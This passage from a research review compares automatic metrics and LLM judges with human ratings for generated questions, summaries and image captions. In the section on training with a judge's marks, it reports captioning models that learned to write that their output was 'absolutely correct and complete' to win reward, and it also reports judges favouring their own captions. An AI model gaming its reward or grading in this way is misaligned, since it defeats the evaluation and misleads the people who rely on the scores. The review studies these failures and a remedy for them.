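| Llama-3, five examples | 71% | 15% | 14% |
| Llama-3, fine-tuned | 58.5% | 26.5% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 96% | 4% | 0% |

With 200 questions per row, a drop from 78.5% to 58.5% is too large to attribute to chance. The assessors said that the examples had led the model to reuse the examples' wording too often, even where this produced unnatural questions.

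The row with five examples helps separate two of the explanations. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so they can't erase anything it knows. Yet they raised the share of unusable questions by 10 points, almost as much as fine-tuning did. Imitating the samples is therefore enough to explain most of the increase from fine-tuning, though fine-tuning also produced more questions that needed small corrections.

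Fine-tuning helped in Fu and colleagues' study but hurt in Poon and colleagues', and differences in their set-ups may explain why. Poon and colleagues didn't give the model a target answer, so fine-tuning couldn't help it match one. Their training set was also small, with 724 questions about storybook passages, while the test passages came from a public school assessment. The model did get better at writing evaluation questions, with the share of its attempts that were of the right kind rising from 20% to 34%. Poon and colleagues report no match-based scores, so their study can't show whether BLEU would have missed the decline.

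No study found in a non-exhaustive search does for captions what Fu and colleagues did for questions.

### Comparisons without a reversal

Prompted models don't always score lower than fine-tuned models on match-based metrics. Few-shot GPT-3.5 nearly matched fine-tuned BART's BLEU on SQuAD, and T5 and Davinci scored almost the same on EduProbe without the long prompt. In *Towards Reliable LLM-based Exam Generation*, Degiovanni and Cabot (2025) found that a prompted model outscored most of the fine-tuned models they compared it with. They used 1,000 test questions from SciQ, a set of crowdsourced science exam questions, and took the fine-tuned models' scores from earlier papers. F1 here combines the precision and recall of matched words.

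| Model | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted with text and answer | 50.4 | 35.0 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted with text only | 31.6 | 18.0 | 36.8 |
| RLLM-EduQG (best fine-tuned) | 51.1 | 36.4 | 56.8 |
| EduQG+ (next best fine-tuned) | 37.2 | 22.4 | 43.0 |

With the answer in its prompt, Llama beat four of the five fine-tuned models on every score. It 
beat the fifth, RLLM-EduQG, on F1 but scored slightly lower on BLEU. Degiovanni and Cabot conclude that recent general models can outperform fine-tuned ones, which is fair for F1 but too strong for BLEU.

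The prompt mattered more than the choice between most of the models. Telling Llama the answer raised its BLEU-1 by 19 points. If any of the fine-tuned models worked without the answer, Llama's row without the answer is the fairer comparison, and in that row its F1 is lower than that of three fine-tuned models.

Llama also produced 85 questions that matched the reference exactly. Some of these may be questions that anyone would write when given the answer, since Llama matched only 23 without it. But SciQ is public, and parts of it may have been in Llama's training data, which would give this prompted model some of the same advantage as a fine-tuned one. Llama's BLEU-1 was almost as high (48.6) on 46 computer science questions from another collection, which suggests that memorization wasn't the main reason for its SciQ score. The study had no human ratings, so we don't know whether teachers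 would have preferred Llama's questions too.

Olney (2023), in *Generating multiple choice questions from a textbook*, has the opposite gap, with careful human ratings but no match-based scores. He turned 120 questions from an anatomy textbook into statements. Macaw, a model fine-tuned on many question datasets, and Bing Chat, prompted with no examples, each wrote a multiple-choice question from each statement and its answer. Nurses, doctors and other health workers rated the results alongside the textbook's own questions. Olney included deliberately damaged questions and kept only raters who could spot them.

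Neither model's questions differed significantly from the textbook's on six of seven measures. Both models scored lower on overall quality, with 86.9 out of 100 for Macaw and 85.5 for Bing Chat, against 93.6 for the textbook. A lack of significant difference doesn't prove equality, but these results show no general preference for the prompted model, Bing Chat. The models also made different errors. Macaw repeated an answer option in 7.5% of its questions, and Bing Chat left the required answer out of the options in 9%.

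Olney's task leaves models little freedom because the input statement already contains most of the question. Macaw also hadn't been trained on this textbook's questions, so it hadn't learned to copy their style. When neither condition for a large score gap holds and both models do the task well, there is little room for human ratings and match-based scores to differ.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

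A decisive test would use one open model and two groups of people writing questions about the same passages and answers. Group A would follow SQuAD's instructions, and Group B would follow different ones, for example to prefer short questions and avoid the passage's own words. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of the model on each group's questions, using the same number of questions for each, and only prompt a third copy. Both groups would also write reference questions for unseen passages.

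Let $S_{ij}$ be the average score of the copy trained on group $i$ when group $j$ wrote the references. The advantage of having trained on the people who set the test is then

$$D=\tfrac12\big[(S_{AA}-S_{BA})+(S_{BB}-S_{AB})\big]$$

Both fine-tuned copies have the same size, pretraining and amount of fine-tuning, so a large $D$ can't come from differences in these. Suppose the copy trained on A's questions beats the prompted copy by 7 BLEU points on A's references, and $D$ is 6. Most of its lead then comes from learning how group A writes. If $D$ is 1, fine-tuning mostly taught it something that helps on both groups' references, such as making the question fit the answer.

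Researchers can test whether there are too few references by having several people in each group write a question for every test passage, then adding these questions as references one at a time. If too few references are the problem, the prompted copy's scores should catch up as more are added, even when they all come from group A. If learned style matters more, the scores should catch up mainly when group B's questions are added. A second prompted version, given group A's instructions and some sample questions, would show how much of the style a model can reproduce without any change to its weights.

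The human ratings have to cover the same outputs as the scores, which they didn't in Goyal and colleagues' study. Some raters should choose the better question, and others should mark whether it fits the answer, because GPT-3.5's rank among the systems Fu and colleagues compared depended on that criterion. To control for length, researchers could sample several questions from each copy and pair those of equal length, which avoids a length limit that might itself make the output worse.

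The number of passages depends on how strong a preference one wants to detect. Shaib and colleagues found that 50 articles were enough to pick the raters' favourite, but they drew each set of 50 from the same 100 articles, so the test was an easy one. If $d$ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, a standard approximation for the number of independent comparisons is

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.25}{d^2}=\frac{1.96}{d^2}$$

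To have an 80% chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 50 comparisons if the win rate is 70% and about 200 if it is 60%. It needs more than 1,200 if the win rate is 54%, like StableLM's over Flan-T5 in Shaib and colleagues' overall ranking.

For captions, the test pictures should also include landmarks and brands that the model can name before fine-tuning, because forgetting is more plausible for captions than for questions. Researchers would compare how often each copy of the model names them in a caption, then ask the fine-tuned copies directly what the picture shows, to see whether they can still name them. Raters could then compare captions from before and after fine-tuning to show whether readers miss the names, and whether they mind the invented details that fine-tuning removes.

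## Whether scores that judge meaning agree with people

If the word-matching rule is at fault, a score that judges the meaning of a question or caption should rank outputs as people do, without new references, a retrained model or different raters. Some of these scores compare an output's meaning with a reference's. Others use the passage or image instead of a reference.

### Scores for questions

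Q-BLEU, which Nema and Khapra proposed in 2018, only partly accounts for meaning. It still matches words against a reference question, but it gives more credit for the words that make a question answerable. It sorts words into four kinds: names, other content words, question words such as "who", and function words such as "the". For each kind, it compares the number of matching words with the numbers in the output and the reference. It then weights each kind, using weights that Nema and Khapra chose to fit people's ratings of answerability.

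$$P=\sum_k w_k\frac{m_k}{o_k},\quad R=\sum_k w_k\frac{m_k}{r_k},\quad A=\frac{2PR}{P+R},\quad \text{Q-BLEU}=\delta A+(1-\delta)\,\text{BLEU}$$

Suppose names have a weight of 0.6, content words 0.2 and the other two kinds 0.1 each. For the earlier reference, "Who wrote the novel Dracula", the question "Who wrote the novel Emma" matches everything but the name, so its $A$ is 0.4. The good paraphrase, "Which author created Dracula", matches only the name, so its $A$ is 0.6. But the paraphrase has a BLEU of 0, compared with 0.67 for the question about Emma, so its Q-BLEU is higher only if $\delta$ is above 0.77. Q-BLEU penalises the wrong name more heavily than BLEU does, but it still gives no credit for "author" where the reference has "wrote".

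RQUGE scores a generated question without a reference question. A question-answering model takes the passage and the generated question and produces an answer, and a second model rates how close that answer is to the intended one. The paraphrase should pass, because the passage names Bram Stoker as the author of Dracula. The Emma question should fail, unless the answering model ignores the title and returns the only author in the passage.

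The human ratings in QGEval, Fu and colleagues' benchmark, suggest how much a perfect score of this kind could achieve. Across the seven models in the earlier table, the rank correlation between BLEU and the mean human rating is only 0.21. Without GPT-4 it is 0.94, so BLEU makes one large mistake here rather than many small ones. Ranking the seven models by the raters' own marks for fit to the answer gives a correlation of 0.96 and puts GPT-4 narrowly first. (Those marks are part of the mean and vary more than the rest, so a high correlation is expected.)

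Real scores fall well short of this. Fu and colleagues found that existing metrics agreed poorly with the raters across the seven criteria. An answering model can also give high scores to bad questions, such as Hosking and Riedel's "who in anglicans ?", or to easy ones, as RQUGE did on HotpotQA.

Asking a language model to judge a question directly works better than matching words. In Nguyen and colleagues' HotpotQA test, GPT-3.5's ratings agreed with human ratings far better than BLEU or BERTScore did. But GPT-3.5 had also written some of the questions, so part of the agreement might come from bias toward its own output.

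### A judge model on the GPT-3 summaries

The same doubt applies to the most direct test of a judge model on a case where people and match-based scores are known to give opposite rankings. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning*, Jain, Keshava and colleagues (2023) used the GPT-3 news summaries that readers had preferred despite their low ROUGE scores. Their judge, text-davinci-003, was itself a GPT-3 model. Its prompt contained four summaries with human marks, followed by the summary to be rated, and the model continued the pattern with a number.

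The judge scored four properties separately. It was given only the summary for fluency and coherence, but also the article for factual consistency and a reference summary for relevance. Three people rated the summaries of 100 CNN articles on the same properties. The table gives the overall figures, and higher is better in every column.

| Summaries by | Raters (1 to 5) | ROUGE-L | BARTScore | Judge model |
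|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (prompted) | 4.80 | 22.09 | −1.25 | 0.937 |
| BRIO (fine-tuned) | 4.65 | 28.20 | −0.71 | 0.929 |
| T0 | 4.27 | 26.63 | −0.96 | 0.904 |

The judge model ranked the three systems in the same order as the raters, both overall and on each of the four properties. ROUGE-L and BARTScore both ranked GPT-3 last. The raters' articles came from the same 500 on which Goyal and colleagues had computed ROUGE, so a difference in news sets can't explain this reversal.

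BARTScore's failure matters for the view under test because the version that Jain and colleagues used did not compare summaries with references. It measures how probable a summary is, given the article, according to the pretrained model BART. One widely used version of BARTScore uses a BART fine-tuned on CNN and Daily Mail summaries. If Jain and colleagues used that version, it would favour BRIO's way of writing for much the same reason as ROUGE does. This would show that a score can favour the references' style even when it is not given the references.

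All three automatic scores rank BRIO above T0, as people do. The judge model matches human judgements better than the others only in its ranking of GPT-3, where a preference for its own family's writing would also improve the match. It scored GPT-3 only 0.008 higher than BRIO. A judge from an unrelated family would have made the result much stronger.

On single summaries from an older set covering 16 systems, the judge's correlations with raters were only 0.02 to 0.11 higher than BARTScore's. The correlations also depended on the choice of the four examples. For factual consistency, the correlation was 0.49 with examples drawn at random but 0.30 with examples chosen to cover the whole range of marks. This was probably because nearly all the summaries deserved high marks and the low-marked examples pulled the judge's marks towards the middle.

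### SPICE and CLIPScore

SPICE was an early attempt to score captions by meaning. It breaks a caption such as "a red fire hydrant spewing water" down into a hydrant, water, the fact that the hydrant is red, and the fact that it is spewing water. It then compares these items with those from the reference captions and takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall as the score, so word order and stock phrases hardly matter.

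CLIPScore compares the caption with the image instead. CLIP turns each into a vector, and the score is a rescaled cosine similarity between the two:

$$\text{CLIPScore}=2.5\,\max\big(\cos(v_{\text{image}},v_{\text{caption}}),\,0\big)$$

On short captions, scores that judge meaning agree with people moderately better than match-based scores do. On Flickr8k-Expert's rated captions, Sarto and colleagues list Kendall correlations with people of 0.45 for SPICE and 0.51 for CLIPScore, against 0.44 for CIDEr. FLEUR, which uses the vision-language model LLaVA to score captions, reaches 0.53. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) report 0.60 for GPT-4o on the same dataset in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*.

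Using the image helps a score most in detecting invented details. In a test where one of two captions names a wrong object, FLEUR rates the accurate caption higher 96.8% of the time, compared with 85.7% for CIDEr and 75.5% for SPICE. SPICE does worst even though it was designed to compare objects.

### Fourteen models and 6,522 votes

Current models write much longer captions than those in Flickr8k, and the older results don't hold for them. In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) collected 6,522 human votes on detailed captions by 14 vision-language models and people. The photographs came from DOCCI, a dataset of everyday scenes with long, careful human descriptions. The researchers used these descriptions both as rivals to the models' captions and as references for the scores that need them.

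The researchers first had annotators score captions from 1 to 5, but the annotators disagreed too much because most captions covered the main content. The researchers then switched to showing an annotator a photograph with two anonymous captions, and the annotator chose the better one or declared a tie. Under the guidelines, annotators were to judge precision and informativeness, penalize invented objects heavily, and ignore length and style, except that a noticeably overlong caption should lose to a shorter one of similar quality. The annotators were graduate students in language processing, including the first four authors, and took 142 seconds per pair on average.

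To turn votes into a ranking, Cheng and colleagues gave each model a strength $\xi$ and fitted the strengths to the votes with the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_i-\xi_j)}}$$

A model's strength rises more when it beats a strong model than when it beats a weak one. GPT-4o matched or slightly outperformed the human writers, while most open models were well behind.

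The researchers then replaced every human vote with an automatic score's verdict and recomputed the ranking. They set a threshold for each numerical score so that it produced about as many ties as people did. The table gives the share of pairs on which each score agreed with people, for all pairs, for pairs of models far apart in the ranking, and for the closest pairs. The last two columns compare each score's ranking of the 14 models with the human ranking. The number of misordered pairs, out of 91 model pairs, is calculated from the study's Kendall correlations.

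| Score | All pairs | Far apart | Closest | Rank correlation (Spearman) | Model pairs misordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | 26.6% | 35.5% | −0.574 | 66 |
| CIDEr | 38.4% | 37.8% | 38.7% | −0.279 | 55 |
| SPICE | 41.7% | 44.1% | 38.7% | 0.275 | 35 |
| BLEU | 47.4% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 0.424 | 31 |
| Output length alone | 58.5% | 67.2% | 52.1% | 0.710 | 19 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 65.7% | 53.0% | 0.785 | 19 |
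| GPT-4o as judge | 62.8% | 74.0% | 55.7% | 0.930 | 9 |
| GPT-4o with a reference | 62.7% | 73.3% | 56.0% | 0.943 | 7 |
| A second person | 68.3% | 81.0% | 62.0% | – | – |

CIDEr's ranking correlates negatively with the raters' ranking. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the many ways of wording a long caption, which leave few n-grams in common. The length penalty may also contribute. If they used CIDEr-D, the usual variant for COCO, a caption 30 words longer or shorter than its reference would keep less than 0.001% of its credit for matching n-grams.

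The results count against the simple view that word matching causes the disagreement. CLIPScore matches no words, yet its ranking of the models agrees least with people's, and SPICE does worse than BLEU. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a text, which cuts off many detailed captions. A variant for longer text raises the correlation only to −0.226, so the cut-off isn't the whole problem. Cheng and colleagues think CLIP's vectors don't capture the fine details that distinguish one long description from another.

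METEOR, which matches words, comes far closer to the raters' ranking. It emphasises recall, so a caption that covers more of the reference scores higher. But choosing the longer caption agrees with people slightly more often than METEOR does, and ranks the same number of model pairs in the wrong order. Some of METEOR's success may come from favouring longer captions, which tend to include more of what the annotators wanted.

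GPT-4o as judge does much better than either, so judging meaning can work if the judge is good enough. Showing it the human description raises the rank correlation from 0.930 to 0.943. With 14 models, that equals correcting about three swaps between neighbours in the ranking, and agreement on single pairs doesn't improve.

All 14 models in CapArena are general models working from a prompt, so it doesn't directly test the reversal between fine-tuned and prompted models. But it shows that a score can fail badly even when no model has trained on the benchmark's references. Shaib and colleagues' finding that ROUGE-1 ranks prompted summarisers tolerably well therefore doesn't extend to CIDEr and long captions.

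### Right on pairs but wrong on rankings

METEOR agrees with people on 57.6% of pairs, slightly less than GPT-4o's 62.8%, but it misorders twice as many pairs of models. Random errors largely cancel over many pairs, but a steady bias towards some models does not.

Suppose people prefer model A to model B in a share $p$ of pairs, and a score gets each verdict wrong with probability $e$, regardless of which model wrote the caption. Let $b$ be any extra advantage the score gives to A's way of writing. The share of pairs that A wins under the score is then

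$$q=\tfrac12+(1-2e)\big(p-\tfrac12\big)+b$$

With $p=0.60$, $e=0.25$ and no bias, A wins 55% of pairs. Random errors halve its lead but leave it ahead. If bias also lowers A's win rate by 8 percentage points, perhaps because its outputs are concise, A wins 47% and the ranking reverses. The score's agreement with people on single pairs would fall from 75% to 67% at worst, which many researchers would still accept.

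Cheng and colleagues measured this kind of error by comparing each model's win rate under a score with its win rate among human judges. The average difference was 8.2 percentage points for METEOR and 4.4 for GPT-4o. Random errors also contribute to these figures, since they pull every win rate towards 50%. But METEOR is only slightly less accurate than GPT-4o on individual comparisons, so extra random errors could explain only part of the gap between the two scores.

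A metric's agreement with people also depends on how its verdicts are combined. On DOCCI, ranking the models by METEOR's scores rather than its pairwise wins and losses raised the correlation with the human ranking from 0.785 to 0.859. The pairwise method may add noise because it counts a win by a tiny margin as much as a clear one.

Even the best judge, GPT-4o, is weak at comparing models of similar quality. For the models nearest each other in the ranking, it agrees with people 55.7% of the time, only 3.6 points more often than a rule that picks the longer caption. A second person agrees 62% of the time, so there is only a little room for improvement. Developers checking whether a new model beats last month's are usually comparing models this close. A judge needs many images to tell which is better, and averaging over many images doesn't remove a consistent bias, which can decide the result.

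### Judges that prefer certain models

Koyama and colleagues looked for such a bias by having 12 vision-language models each write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images and then rate all 54,000 captions. Each model rated every caption twice, once with human references and once without, which gave almost 1.3 million ratings.

A model that gives its own captions high marks may favour its own work, or it may simply write good captions. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers averaged the marks each judge gave each writer, then standardised the averages twice. They first standardised each judge's averages across the 12 writers, to make generous and strict judges comparable, and then standardised each writer's results across the 12 judges. The final score shows whether a model rates its own captions higher than the other judges do, and by how many standard deviations.

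All 12 models favoured their own captions, with or without references. With references, the measure of this bias ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL to 3.02 for InternVL2.5, which is close to the highest value possible with 12 judges. GPT-4o's value was lower with references (0.55, one of the lowest) than without (1.08), but Gemini 2.5 Pro's was higher with them (2.64) than without (1.84). Gemini once described a stack of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most judges marked that caption below their own averages, but Gemini gave it full marks.

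Some judges also favoured related models. LLaVA-1.5 preferred captions from two later LLaVA models that had reused parts of its training, and models built on Qwen tended to favour one another. Choosing a judge other than the model under test therefore does not always prevent this kind of bias.

The measure compares each judge with the other judges rather than with people, so a model whose score correctly reflected a detail the others missed would also seem biased. Standardising also removes the original scale, so a large value doesn't show that the bias is large enough to change a ranking.

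There is some evidence that a model used as a judge need not favour its own captions. *ITIScore* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5's marks with human ratings of 40,800 captions by ten recent models, including GPT-5 itself. Half the captions were short and half long, and 15 people rated each one. GPT-5 did not rank its own captions higher than people did on any of the six criteria, and it ranked them third for the fluency of long captions, where people ranked them first. On four of the criteria, though, people already ranked GPT-5's captions first, so GPT-5 could not have ranked them higher.

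Combining judges reduces the bias. Koyama and colleagues fitted a weighted average of five judges to human ratings. The average's bias toward GPT-4o's captions was 0.23, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. Its Kendall correlation with human ratings was about the same as GPT-4o's on one set of captions (0.564 against 0.561) and slightly lower on Flickr8k-Expert (0.590 against 0.615). Running five models on every caption also takes more computation than running one.

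### Training on a judge's marks

A judge that ranks existing models well can still be a poor target for training, as happened with SPICE and with rewards for generated questions. *RubiCap* includes a recent example, in which the researchers trained captioners by reinforcement learning on scores from 0 to 10. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, was given the image, the new caption and a reference.

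The two smaller captioners eventually stopped describing most test images and instead wrote that the description was "absolutely correct and complete", which the judge rewarded. When GPT-4.1 compared the 3-billion-parameter model's captions from before and after training, the later ones won only 7.8% of the time. The model had been trained with a smaller judge, so its praise for its own captions didn't work on GPT-4.1.

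The remedy in *RubiCap* is to ask the judge narrower questions. For each training image, five strong models write captions, and another call to a language model lists what most of them mention and the student's caption gets wrong or omits. Each gap becomes a yes-or-no test, such as whether the caption gives the words written on a cake. If test $m$ has weight $w_m$ (1 for a minor fault, 3 for a critical one) and result $y_m$ (1 or 0), the reward is

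$$G=\frac{\sum_m w_m y_m}{\sum_m w_m}$$

Self-praise gets no reward here, because it does not meet a requirement such as mentioning the words on a cake. GPT-4.1 preferred a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way to its untrained version in 70.8% of comparisons. But the rewards depend on what the five models agree on, so a mistake that most of them share can become a requirement.

### Captions tested by what they let a model do

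Two other approaches do not ask a judge which caption is better. One, used earlier in *CaptionQA*, tests which questions can be answered from a caption. *CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) divided 346 images into regions, including backgrounds such as walls and sky, and prepared 25,650 multiple-choice questions about them, about 74 per image. A language model reads only the caption and answers each question or chooses "cannot be determined".

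With $M$ questions, $C$ correct answers and $U$ undetermined ones, the overall accuracy splits into two parts:

$$\frac{C}{M}=\underbrace{\frac{C}{M-U}}_{\text{accuracy when answering}}\times\underbrace{\frac{M-U}{M}}_{\text{coverage}}$$

| Captions by | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when answering | Coverage | Tokens per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7% | 93.3% | 73.7% | 561 |
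| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.4% | 93.4% | 58.3% | 349 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.1% | 92.7% | 59.4% | 409 |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.5% | 93.9% | 50.5% | 222 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 94.5% | 36.4% | 173 |

Across all the study's 13 models, accuracy when answering varies by less than two points, so differences in overall accuracy come almost entirely from coverage. Longer captions usually cover more, and the rank correlation between caption length and overall accuracy is 0.86. Huang and colleagues also report accuracy per token, on which GPT-5.5 does far better than Gemini.

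People probably would not rank captions in the same order as overall accuracy does. GPT-4o came last here but was at or near the top of people's rankings in CapArena, although most of the other models here are newer. In Xu and colleagues' ratings of long captions, people scored GPT-5 below Qwen3-VL on completeness (62.8 against 66.9 out of 100) but well above it on relevance (76.6 against 62.9) and fluency (74.6 against 58.2). Counting how many questions a caption can answer measures something like completeness, which is only one of the things people care about.

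The result also depends on the model that reads the captions. Huang and colleagues tested the best three captioners with three different readers. Gemini's accuracy ranged from 43.3% to 78.2% depending on the reader, but the order of the three captioners stayed the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote the questions, which people then checked, so the questions may favour the kind of facts these two models tend to mention.

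The second approach tests whether a model can rebuild the picture from the caption. *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the caption to an image generator, then has a vision-language model answer questions about the new image. If the answers match the original image, the caption has preserved the details those questions cover. Comparing the two pictures pixel by pixel would be pointless, because a faithful caption doesn't specify the exact position of every object.

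The image generator adds its own errors. It may misspell a sign that the caption quoted correctly, or mirror the scene. It may also draw a simplified picture that makes the questions easier to answer, which raises the score of a caption that leaves things out. Different tests can also rank the same models differently. In the comparison by Tang and colleagues, BLIP, which writes brief captions, scored slightly above a LLaVA model (59.6 to 58.2) when questions were answered from the caption, but far below it (48.6 to 59.8) when they were answered from the rebuilt image. Human ratings would be needed to tell which ranking is right, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't yet measured agreement with people.

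Xu and colleagues measured how well a related method agrees with people. Their method, also called ITIScore, gives a vision-language model the original image, the caption and an image rebuilt from the caption. A small added network, trained on human ratings, turns the model's output into scores. Over all six criteria, these scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.63 with human ratings, compared with 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.19 for CLIPScore. But the training ratings came from the same benchmark as the test ratings, an advantage that GPT-5 didn't have.

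Their own comparisons, all using the same vision-language model, show how much each part contributes. The table gives correlations with the raters' relevance ratings.

| Version | Short captions | Long captions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| With the rebuilt image | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| With training on ratings | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| With both | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The rebuilt image helps even without any training on ratings, except on fluency, where it makes almost no difference because a clumsy sentence can still produce a good picture. On two outside datasets whose ratings weren't used in training, ITIScore beat GPT-5 on all six criteria, but by only 0.002 to 0.057. Its correlations there ranged from 0.42 to 0.56, so even this score often disagrees with people on single captions.
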